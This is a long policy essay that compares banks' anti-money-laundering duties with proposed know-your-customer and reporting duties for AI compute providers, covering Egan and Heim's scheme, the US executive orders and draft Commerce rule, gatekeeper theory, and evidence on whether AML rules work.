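# Disanalogies between banks and compute providers as points of oversight

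## Bank duties against money laundering and the proposal to copy them for computing power

Most countries legally require banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions, and report suspicious activity to the government. Since 2021, US officials and AI researchers have proposed similar duties for compute providers, companies that give others access to the computing power ("compute") behind AI systems, usually by renting out chips they own or operate. Such duties make a company a gatekeeper, a private party legally responsible for detecting or preventing wrongdoing by the people who use its service. Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explicitly using banking as their model.

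### One customer at a bank

Money laundering means disguising the origin of money that came from a crime, such as drug dealing, fraud or bribery. The proceeds are hard to spend while they can still be traced to the crime. The anti-money-laundering (AML) regime consists of the laws, supervisors and bank duties meant to keep those proceeds hard to spend.

Suppose a man asks a US bank to open an account for a company that imports furniture. The bank first asks for the company's legal name, address and tax number, and for papers showing that the company exists. These checks are the start of the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which also requires it to find out who owns the company and what the account is for. Ownership is harder to establish, because the importer's shares may belong to a second company, whose shares belong to a third one abroad. The bank has to follow this chain until it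 identifies the people who really own or control the importer, known as its beneficial owners. US rules generally treat someone as a beneficial owner if they own at least a quarter of the company or have substantial control over it, whatever their share.

The bank then rates the risk. An importer with a local owner and modest, predictable sales gets routine treatment. If the business runs on cash, or the owner lives in a country with weak controls, the bank has to do "enhanced due diligence", which means asking more questions about where the money comes from and reviewing the customer more often. To judge a country's controls, banks can use the lists published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989. FATF writes the standards that member countries turn into national law, and its lists name the countries that fail to apply them.

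Once the account is open, the bank compares what happens in it with what the customer said would happen. US banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect the customer. If the importer pays in $9,500 on Monday, $9,500 on Tuesday and $9,000 at another branch on Wednesday, he may be structuring, which means splitting an activity into pieces so that each stays below a reporting threshold. US law treats structuring as a crime in its own right.

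When the bank's compliance staff cannot find an innocent explanation, they file a suspicious activity report. They do not have to prove a crime or even know which crime they suspect, and they may not tell the customer. The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, the government body that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that is also a regulator and investigator. A report about one furniture importer may be of little use alone, but it is more useful when combined with another bank's report about the same owner or with information from a foreign unit. The Egmont Group exists so that 166 of these units can share such intelligence. There is dispute over how much crime the whole system stops.

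### Computing power for hire

Training an AI model is a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does well on its training data. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both need specialised chips in data centres, and the largest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Few developers can afford to build and maintain that much hardware, so many rent it. The chips stay in the provider's building, customers use them over a network, and the provider can cut off access at any time.

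The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Total FLOP measures how much work went into a model. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, and from the bill they can estimate the total. Take a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, where each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of its top speed. That makes 21.6 million chip-hours, and

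$$21.6\times10^{6}\ \text{h}\times 3600\ \text{s/h}\times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 0.4\approx 3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The provider can find every figure in this calculation on its own invoice, except the 40 percent. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the customer would owe about $43 million. That is the same order of magnitude as the $50 million estimate Egan and Heim cite for training OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

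### From hackers to AI models

The first official step was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers and storage on which customers run whatever software they choose) to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order also allowed the Commerce Secretary to bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for whole countries, that repeatedly abused servers in this way. Commentators soon compared the duties to those of banks. A law-firm alert published two days later, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*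 (2021), described them as "know your customer" requirements. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* drew the same comparison and reported that Commerce had 180 days to act.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules entered the debate over AI in May 2023, when Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that called for a KYC programme. Its president, Brad Smith, pressed for KYC-inspired techniques again in Senate testimony that September. Microsoft is one of the largest compute providers, so the duty would fall on Microsoft too. Egan and Heim saw this support as goodwill that a regulator could use, but they also warned that a government with little expertise of its own might be captured by the firms it supervises.

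Their own paper followed in October 2023 and had two aims. The first was to close a gap in export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them by the hour, and nobody was formally required to notice. The second was to let the US government see early who was training the most capable models, whatever country they came from, so that the results would not surprise it.

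### Egan and Heim's scheme

A bank has to identify every account holder, however small the balance. Egan and Heim would exempt almost every cloud customer and apply the checks only to those whose accumulated compute approached the amount used to train the leading models of the day. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. The government would revise the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold as better algorithms get the same result from less compute, or raise it as society learns to cope with such models. Banking has no real counterpart to this threshold, because the $10,000 line for cash determines which transactions a bank must report, not which customers it must identify.

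If a threshold applies to accumulated use, nobody knows a customer's total until the customer has used it. Egan and Heim address this problem in an appendix, where they rely mostly on the sales process. An order large enough to matter involves thousands of scarce chips and tens of millions of dollars, so the customer has to negotiate with a sales team, and the provider knows about the order well in advance. For the remaining cases they propose a running count, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. They expected few such cases because they thought customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more. That is plausible given what training runs cost, but they had no usage data to support it.

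The proposed identity checks closely follow banking practice. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, along with lists of its directors, senior managers and board. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. The definition of a beneficial owner, including its 25 percent threshold, comes from FinCEN. Egan and Heim thought customers could easily supply this information because their banks had already asked for it.

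They suggested checking the answers against government registries, and hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful as a disguise. The Treasury largely ended that hope in August 2026, when it announced a final rule that permanently exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, according to *Distance from the Truth* (2026). Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to file. Banks still have a separate duty to identify owners. A compute provider dealing with an American shell company would have to identify the owners itself or trust what the customer said.

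The customer would also explain in general terms what the compute was for and, if it planned to sublet any, to whom. The provider would then watch for departures from the plan, such as a contract that grows beyond the stated project, or use that looks like training when the customer had announced inference. This corresponds to a bank's ongoing monitoring. Egan and Heim kept the monitoring coarse, basing it on chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked, so that providers would not have to look at a customer's code or data.

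Reporting departs further from the original. A bank's staff decide largely for themselves what looks suspicious. In Egan and Heim's scheme the government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the provider would report the customers who match. They offer candidates for the list:

- presence on US sanctions lists or on the Entity List, which names organisations that US exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence;
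- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, or internet addresses and heavy data traffic that lead there;
- funding whose source is unclear;
- a home country on the FATF's high-risk list, which in August 2023 meant North Korea, Iran and Myanmar;
- a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally take.

A bank's compliance officer would recognise every entry on the list except the last. Using the list would be closer to sanctions screening than to writing a suspicious activity report, because the provider would look for matches and have less room to act on a hunch.

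Egan and Heim also expected customers to copy the evasions used in banking. One is structuring, which here means splitting a large project into smaller ones that each stay under the threshold and spreading them over several accounts or providers. A provider can look for one customer posing as many, but it cannot see its competitors' records, so the proposal has providers share information. US antitrust law may prevent this, and Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance or, if necessary, a statute. They also borrowed other enforcement measures from finance: rewards for whistleblowers, an international body modeled on the FATF, and fines large enough to deter violations, since US banks mostly ignored their reporting duties until a penalty in 1985 prompted them to comply. Computing had no equivalent of FinCEN, so they proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department with the power to order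 a provider to pause or end service to a customer.

Egan and Heim did not expect compute providers to carry a burden like that of banks, whose US compliance costs they put at $40.7 billion for 2022. Only a few customers would cross the threshold, and the providers able to serve them, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, could easily pay for the checks. Egan and Heim's design therefore already accounts for the fact that compute customers are fewer than bank customers. Their expectation of a lighter burden depends on the government moving the threshold. By their figures, the compute used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so after three years a fixed threshold would be 8 to 64 times below the frontier, with many more developers above it.

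### Order 14110 and the proposed rule of January 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on October 30, 2023. Two of its provisions extended Trump's order from hacking to AI. Commerce was to propose rules requiring US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers too, and to report whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the threshold for such a model was 10^26 operations, about three times the example above. The order also introduced reporting on large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives these as clusters exceeding 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just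 under twelve days.

Commerce wrote one draft rule to carry out both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. The bureau, which also administers export controls, had begun work on Trump's order in September 2021, two months after the deadline, with a call for comments that drew 21 replies.

Most of the draft concerns customer identity. It would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service, and every US reseller, to have a written "Customer Identification Program", a term taken from bank regulation. Providers had told the bureau that they normally collected an email address and a means of payment. The draft would also have required them to collect every customer's name, address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to record the source of payment. They would then have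 had to verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, through documents or other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The bureau borrowed the banks' 25 percent ownership threshold too, but left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify their programmes to the bureau annually. If a provider knew that a foreign reseller had failed to fix problems with its identification programme, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

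The training report was a separate duty. Within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it, a provider would have had to tell the bureau who the foreign customer and its ultimate owners were, how they paid, how many operations the run would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected its model weights against theft. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs. In one of the bureau's examples, which goes beyond ordinary rental, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. It would have to report if it had reason to believe the credits would be used to train such a model. Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions.

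The bureau left the technical conditions that make a model reportable, including any compute figure, to interpretive rules it would publish later.

The draft covered more small customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, but fewer of the largest. It would have applied to small foreign customers of an ordinary web host, as well as to proxy services and free trials. The bureau could estimate only that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply, and the higher figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country. But an American company with no foreign owners could have trained the most powerful model in the world on rented chips without triggering verification or a report. The bureau had little choice, since both orders concerned foreign persons. Egan and Heim had hoped for two tiers, with light checks on everyone and thorough ones at the frontier.

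The draft also had no general requirement to report suspicious activity. The bureau only asked for comments on whether providers should have to submit the "red flags" they came across. Its training report depends on who the customer is and what model they are training, regardless of suspicion, so it resembles the $10,000 cash report.

### What became of the rule

Business objected to the foundations. In April 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind Order 13984 itself, calling KYC requirements costly and burdensome. Commerce had issued no final rule when the administration changed. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148, as *L-MARS* (2025), a study of AI systems that answer legal questions, records from official sources. (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation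 to Order 14179, which came three days later and dealt with what agencies had done under the revoked order.)

The revocation removed the mandate for the training reports and for the duties on foreign resellers, the two parts most concerned with AI. The verification of foreign customers rests on Trump's own 2021 order, so the repeal of a Biden order did not remove its basis, but it has made no visible progress. AGORA, a public database of AI law, lists the draft as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) does not mention it, which is weak evidence that it has stalled, since a review of export controls might omit a cloud rule anyway. The draft is most likely dormant, with neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal.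 Meanwhile, Commerce has used export licences to regulate rented chips, in a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US compute providers therefore have no general duty today like the one banks have. The proposal still has supporters, and some would go further than Egan and Heim did. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". In that version, providers would log all use of their chips against verified identities and refuse compute above the threshold to anyone unverified. Inspectors would examine the providers' records, usage logs and system settings.

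## The argument from banks to compute providers, premise by premise

Legal scholars had a theory of gatekeepers long before anyone applied it to AI, and most of it goes back to Reinier Kraakman. His paper *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a company's false accounts, and without that approval the company cannot sell its shares to the public. The law therefore punishes both the accountant who approves false accounts and the company that wrote them.

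### When a gatekeeper is worth having

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions in full. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeepers' own incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or where else they could take their business. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, since a gatekeeper that has to suspect its customers will have more friction with all of them.

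The condition about penalties needs some explanation, because the obvious response to crime is to punish criminals. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, starts from the economist Gary Becker's model of deterrence. Someone considering a crime that would bring a gain *g* faces a probability *p* of getting caught and a penalty *s*, and holds back if

$$p \times s > g.$$

Detection is expensive and fines are cheap to impose, but a government cannot rely on catching very few people and fining them enormous sums, because people cannot pay more than they own. If a launderer earns $50,000 on a job and the police catch one launderer in twenty, the fine has to exceed $1 million to deter. A launderer with only $200,000 to lose will hold back only if the chance of capture is above one in four, however large the fine. Prison can add to the penalty, but it costs the public money, and a government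 that threatens the maximum penalty for small crimes cannot threaten a harsher one for large crimes. The remaining option is to catch more people. A bank already sees its customers' transactions, so it may notice a crime earlier and more cheaply than the police can.

Among the gatekeepers Kraakman describes, a "bouncer" turns away customers who fail a simple test, a "whistleblower" alerts the authorities, and a "chaperone" stays close enough to a client to understand and influence its business. A bank acts as a bouncer when it opens an account and as a whistleblower when it files a suspicious activity report. Egan and Heim's scheme would give compute providers both of these roles but not the chaperone's, because they would never see the customer's code.

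A later theory gives intermediaries a wider role. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary between them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors for all the food the country imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors who do some of the monitoring. Regulators can use intermediaries even where direct regulation has not failed, because intermediaries do some things better or more cheaply, such as getting access to the target or judging a technical question. But an intermediary that monitors a target has to be independent of it, and such monitoring can fail badly. Accredited private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a deadly fire there in 2012.

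### The six premises

Put together, the two theories give an argument for duties on compute providers with six premises:

1. The harm needs a service that the intermediary sells. Criminals with large proceeds need accounts and transfers, and developers of dangerous models need thousands of specialised chips.
2. Governments cannot deter the wrongdoers well enough by acting against them directly.
3. The intermediaries are few enough for a government to supervise.
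4. They can tell harmful customers from harmless ones.
5. When they refuse or report a harmful customer, the harm stops.
6. The law can induce them to do all this at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman's conditions do not include the premise about supervision. That premise matters because a duty on banks must itself be enforced. His condition about weak private incentives belongs under the premise about cost. If providers already had good commercial reasons to vet their customers, a legal duty would add paperwork and change little.

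None of the premises has to be completely true. A provider that spots half of its harmful customers is still useful. But the shortfalls multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 percent of the harm needs rented chips, that 80 percent of providers comply, that they spot half of the harmful customers, and that half of those they turn away find no other supplier. The duty then prevents

$$0.9\times0.8\times0.5\times0.5=0.18,$$

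or 18 percent of the harm. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how bad the harm is. One very weak premise is enough to bring the figure close to zero.

Banks have carried such duties for decades, but this supports giving them to compute providers only if the duties work for banks and compute providers resemble banks at each premise. The resemblance could break down if, for example, customers can get chips elsewhere, providers have a stake in their customers, providers see too little of what customers do, or a report comes too late. The comparison with banks is attractive partly because it seems to make checking these premises unnecessary.

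### Whether governments can deter AI developers directly

Money laundering is a crime of concealment, and the police often start without a suspect's name, which is one reason a bank's report can help them. The developers of the leading AI models, by contrast, are companies with offices, investors and publicity departments, and they announce their models themselves. A government that wants to know what they are training can order them to disclose it and fine them if they refuse.

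Several governments already regulate developers in this way. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and all developers above the threshold to report critical incidents to the state. New York followed that December with the similar RAISE Act. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required the operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train such models, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 left that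 requirement out.

For the best-known developers, then, the premise that direct deterrence fails looks false, or at least unproven. A duty on compute providers could still be worth having, but its supporters must show what it would add. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) similarly argues that gatekeeper rules against corporate wrongdoing are justified only if, alongside direct liability, they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. It argues that this is difficult and perhaps impossible to prove to a sceptical policymaker, because so many complex conditions have to hold.

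One possible answer is that no fine could match the worst harms. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the damage would exceed any company's assets, so even a rich developer would be in the same position as the launderer with $200,000. This is a good objection to relying on lawsuits after the event, but a weaker one to laws like California's, which penalise a developer for failing to publish a plan or report an incident. The developer can easily pay those fines, and the government can impose them before a disaster happens. The size of the harm is therefore a reason for rules in advance, but it does not settle whether they should bind the developer, the compute provider or both.

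*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) offers a better answer, one that would keep the rules on developers. The paper argues that governments often rely on what developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. When it was written, neither Biden's order nor the proposed EU act had worked out a practical system of spot checks. A compute provider keeps its own records, at least for billing, and can use them to check what a developer says. The paper proposes four jobs for providers: securing models and data centres against theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules.

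Suppose a developer tells a European regulator that it trained a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Its provider's invoice shows 10,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they would have done about 5.2×10^25 operations. The developer's figure is only about 15 percent of that, when around 40 percent would be more usual. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or time spent on inference, but the invoice gives the regulator a reason to ask.

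This check covers only part of what a regulator wants to know. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably learn to tell training from inference and measure how much compute a job used. Providers cannot currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore help show that a model is large enough for the European or Californian law to apply, but could say very little about whether the developer obeyed that law, since most of the duties concern testing, planning and reporting. The regulator has to find that out from the developer. In Europe this is easier than it was in 2024, because the Commission has since gained the power to evaluate models itself.

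A provider that checks a known developer's figures is more like an employer who sends wage figures to the tax office than a bank that reports a furniture importer. The tax office already knows who the employee is and uses the employer's figures to check the tax return. This fits the three-party theory well, since the regulator uses the intermediary for its access to information, whether or not direct regulation has failed. The theory's concern about independence also applies, because the provider's figures are a weak check if the developer owns the data centre or the provider owns part of the developer.

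Providers could also identify developers who report nothing. For some of these developers, the premise about deterrence holds much as it does for launderers. A company in a country that ignores American law has little reason to fear an American fine, but it loses access to its chips as soon as an American provider cuts it off. A front company can dissolve before anyone collects a fine. A thief who has copied a finished model's weights will not register as its developer. The comparison with banks works best for customers like these, though it is unclear how many there are or how many need enough compute to stand out.

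What the law should require depends on whether the regulator is checking a known developer or looking for a hidden one. To check a known developer, the regulator needs total chip-hours but not personal details such as the directors' passport numbers. To find a hidden developer, it needs the identity checks that Egan and Heim borrowed from banks, including the search for beneficial owners. A scheme with both aims needs both sets of requirements, but each set needs its own justification.

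### What the banking regime has achieved

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* assumes that KYC has succeeded in finance. Heim and colleagues claim less, citing AML standards as one of several precedents, along with requirements that airlines verify passengers' identities and telecoms companies retain customer data. These precedents show that governments can impose such duties and that companies can carry them out on a large scale, but not that the duties reduce crime.

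In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) looked for signs that the system works. Mirko Nazzari is a political scientist at the University of Sassari, and Peter Reuter is a criminologist at the University of Maryland who co-wrote a similar assessment in 2005. They worked through a large body of financial documents and news articles, according to *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, an article in Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news service. Their study is a review of evidence; an experiment would be hard to arrange because most of the world has adopted some version of the regime, leaving few places for comparison.

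They found no evidence that money laundering is declining, or that it has become more difficult or more expensive. Expense is a useful measure because launderers should charge more for their services if banks are making the work harder. Maryland Today adds that less than 5 percent of the money is ever recouped. In a passage that RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* quotes, Nazzari and Reuter call the failure to reduce either laundering or the crimes behind it "uncontested". (RUSI is a British think tank on defence and security.)

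The word may be a little strong. Judge and Kashyap, in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also find the American regime expensive and seemingly far from effective, but they consider it an obvious improvement on having no rules. Both views can be right, because Nazzari and Reuter looked for a fall in laundering over time and found none, but without the regime it might have grown much faster, especially as global finance kept adding new ways to launder money. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the regime, so the fairest conclusion is that it has no demonstrated effect on the amount of laundering, which is not enough to support citing banks as a success.

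Nazzari and Reuter do find that the regime helps the police. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, which summarises the study, says suspicious activity reports frequently support US investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and others who launder large sums. The reports add details or corroborate other evidence, so they seem most useful once investigators have a suspect. An Italian study that RUSI describes found that, of the reports filed in Italy between 2009 and 2021, one in 16 contributed relevant information to an ongoing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation.

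Filing more reports has not helped much. The Italian researchers found that accuracy appeared to decline as the number of reports rose. Another study, of the European Union, found that each additional report contributed less to money-laundering convictions. RUSI describes a long-standing concern about "defensive" filing, in which banks report a customer mainly because they fear what the regulator will do if they don't.

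### Why it has done so little

Nazzari and Reuter blame both governments and banks. The rich countries that pushed for the regime have not applied all of it at home. The United States, for example, did not extend it to lawyers and real estate professionals, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. Major banks have repeatedly failed to do what the law requires because they lack the commitment or the necessary skills and systems. Virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid fines for violations, often in the billions of dollars. TD Bank agreed to pay $3 billion in 2024. Many of the violations involved the board of directors.

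Supervisors did too little about it. Maryland Today reports that criminal prosecutions are rare and that investigations take long enough for executives to change jobs. Studies reviewed by Nazzari and Reuter suggest that large fines raise a bank's share price, if they affect it at all. A launderer's business is often profitable, so a bank may prefer to keep it and pay the fines. RUSI cites a 2022 survey in which 79 percent of senior compliance decision-makers said they regularly choose to incur AML fines. The survey comes from ComplyAdvantage, which sells compliance software, and this is a strange thing for an executive to admit, so the exact number deserves some suspicion. But the result fits the banks' record of repeated violations.

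Criminals have also been able to avoid banks. Judge and Kashyap describe how closer scrutiny of banks gave launderers a reason to use money services businesses, which transfer money or cash cheques without being banks. Congress extended the rules to these businesses in 1994, but FinCEN delegated their supervision to the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, whose oversight is reportedly far from effective. Banks face much closer supervision, so they spend more on compliance and seem to comply better.

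This record bears on several of the six premises. Banks have struggled to identify harmful customers, governments have struggled to supervise all the relevant firms, and the law has not reliably made the largest banks comply. The premise that launderers are hard to deter directly still holds, but it shows only that some help would be welcome, not that banks can provide it.

### What it costs

Estimates of the cost are rough. Nazzari and Reuter give only an order of magnitude, "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars globally". RUSI puts it at more than $200 billion for 2023 without saying who produced the figure, which is close to the $206 billion that LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another seller of compliance products, published that year. The figure covers compliance with financial crime rules generally, so part of it may have little to do with laundering. Egan and Heim's $40.7 billion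 was for the United States alone. Sellers of compliance products have an interest in high estimates, but even half of $200 billion would be a large cost for a benefit that researchers have trouble finding.

These figures exclude the harm to innocent customers, which Kraakman wanted to count. Maryland Today describes Alida, a retiree who lost her account after someone deposited a suspicious $10,000 in it under her name. She could not receive her Social Security payments, no other bank in Maryland would take her, and clearing her record took 16 months. Banks also drop whole groups of customers they consider risky, a practice known as de-risking. Refugees are sometimes unable to send money home, and South Sudan has trouble obtaining international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations.

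Huang explains why banks may take more precautions than society needs. A bank that checks its customers more strictly than its competitors drives some criminals to them. The competitors then become stricter too, and every bank ends up spending more without gaining an advantage. Banks have little reason to stop, because they do not bear the harm to the customers they turn away. An industry that neglects its duties towards profitable clients can still be too strict with others, such as refugees, because a bank loses almost nothing by closing their accounts.

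Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective AML, civil liberties and access to banking. They think the American system could improve considerably before it has to trade one of these goals for another. Some of the regime's drawbacks therefore come from how governments designed it, and a new regime for compute would not have to repeat them.

### Which failures compute oversight would share

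The conflict between profit and compliance would carry over to compute providers and would probably be worse. Huang suggests that banks offering basic deposit accounts have little conflict of interest, because each account brings in so little. That is plausible for ordinary accounts, but not for the large clients that make laundering profitable. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, a compute provider would have to check only large clients. Turning away the customer in the earlier example would cost the provider about $43 million in revenue, and fines would have to be large by comparison to make a difference. Huang recounts that after the accounting scandal at Enron, the law professor John Coffee proposed basing gatekeepers' penalties on their annual revenue. A similar rule could work for compute providers, and the EU already bases developers' fines on annual revenue.

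Punishing providers only after a customer had caused harm would also be a mistake. Huang argues that gatekeepers take less care to turn wrongdoers away when the authorities catch fewer of them, because the gatekeepers' own failures then go undiscovered. If dangerous uses of compute are rare, a careless provider could go for years without consequences. A supervisor would therefore have to inspect providers' checks and penalise a provider for skipping them, even if no harm had followed.

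Governments are applying the idea unevenly. The United States, home to most of the largest providers, never finished its customer-identification rule. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Banking still has the same problem after more than 35 years of international standards.

Supervision should be easier, at least for the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data-centre fleets. A small team of examiners could get to know each of them well. Resellers and smaller data-centre companies are the more likely weak point. If a regulator leaves them to an agency with other priorities, as FinCEN did with money services businesses, customers who want to avoid checks can use them instead.

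Compute oversight is most likely to improve on bank oversight in the volume of reports. With a threshold near the level of the leading models, a government office might get few enough reports to read every one carefully. But someone would have to keep updating the threshold. Judge and Kashyap point out that the $10,000 trigger for cash reports has not changed since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, although inflation has reduced its value to roughly an eighth of what it was. A fixed compute threshold would go out of date much faster. Judge and Kashyap also describe the bank regime's history as largely a one-way ratchet, adding duties and covering more firms over time.

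Compute providers would probably also be able to help investigators as banks help the police. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records partly so that investigators can work out, after an incident, who was responsible. These records would serve roughly the same purpose as the suspicious activity reports that banks file. Supporters of compute oversight also hope to learn about a dangerous model before anyone uses it, but there is little evidence from banking that reports can provide such early warning.

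## How computing power differs from money

A bank customer can keep withdrawn money, give it to someone else or spend it years later, but a customer who rents chips can use them only while the rental lasts, and then keeps whatever they produced. This difference affects how much a provider can achieve by turning a customer away, and how much a government can learn from a reporting threshold.

### Dollars and chip-hours

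Rented compute can't be saved up like money. If a criminal leaves $10,000 in a safe for a year, it loses only a little of its value to inflation. A chip-hour is gone when the hour is over, whether or not anyone used it. To store compute, a customer has to own the chips. Egan and Heim saw this as a reason to supervise rentals instead of relying only on limits on chip sales. The US government cannot take back a chip after it has left the country, and the buyer can combine it with others to build a large cluster. A rental customer has only the computing power it is using at that moment, which the provider can reduce or cut off.

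Money and compute share some economic properties. Owners can keep others from using either, and two people cannot use the same dollar or the same chip at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Compute is also easy to count. These properties are a large part of the paper's case for governing AI through its hardware.

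Dollars are interchangeable, which complicates anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. Patrick McKenzie's *Money laundering and AML compliance* describes the rules as an attempt to make banks ignore this in certain situations and treat a drug dealer's dollar differently from everyone else's. Nothing on a banknote or in a bank's database marks a dollar as dirty, so the bank has to form an opinion about where it came from.

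Chip-hours don't come from an earlier crime, as laundered money does, but their value depends on how the chips are connected. In training, each chip works through part of a batch of data, makes a small improvement to the model's weights and shares it with the other chips. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A million chip-hours in one building with fast links are therefore worth much more to a developer than a million chip-hours on scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train over home internet connections by the simplest method. Better methods have weakened this constraint a good deal, but money launderers don't face it, because $1 million split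 across a hundred accounts is still worth $1 million.

Money also continues to exist after it is spent. McKenzie describes the three traditional stages of laundering. The criminal first gets cash into the financial system ("placement"), then moves it between accounts, shell companies and countries to confuse investigators ("layering"), and finally turns it into something that looks legitimate, such as an apartment building ("integration"). Every transfer between banks leaves a record at both ends, so a patient investigator can sometimes follow the chain back to the crime.

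Unlike money, compute is used up, so it leaves no chain of later transactions to trace. A reseller may stand between the provider and the final customer, so an investigator may have to work through several contracts to find out who used the chips. The user keeps the output, such as a set of model weights, and can copy it to places where no provider keeps records.

### Stopping a run halfway, or a day too late

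A bank that discovers a crime late may still be able to freeze what is left in the account, and a court can order the forfeiture of the money or of a building bought with it. McKenzie considers forfeiture one of the aims of AML practice in the United States. Governments recover little this way, but the money still exists somewhere and they can keep looking for it.

Now suppose a customer plans a month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the provider cuts off access after two weeks. The run stops immediately, and the provider can rent the chips to someone else. How much the customer loses depends on where it keeps its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training in case of a hardware failure. If the only checkpoints are in the provider's storage, the provider can lock the customer out and the work is lost. A customer that has saved a checkpoint elsewhere can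 continue at another provider and loses only some time.

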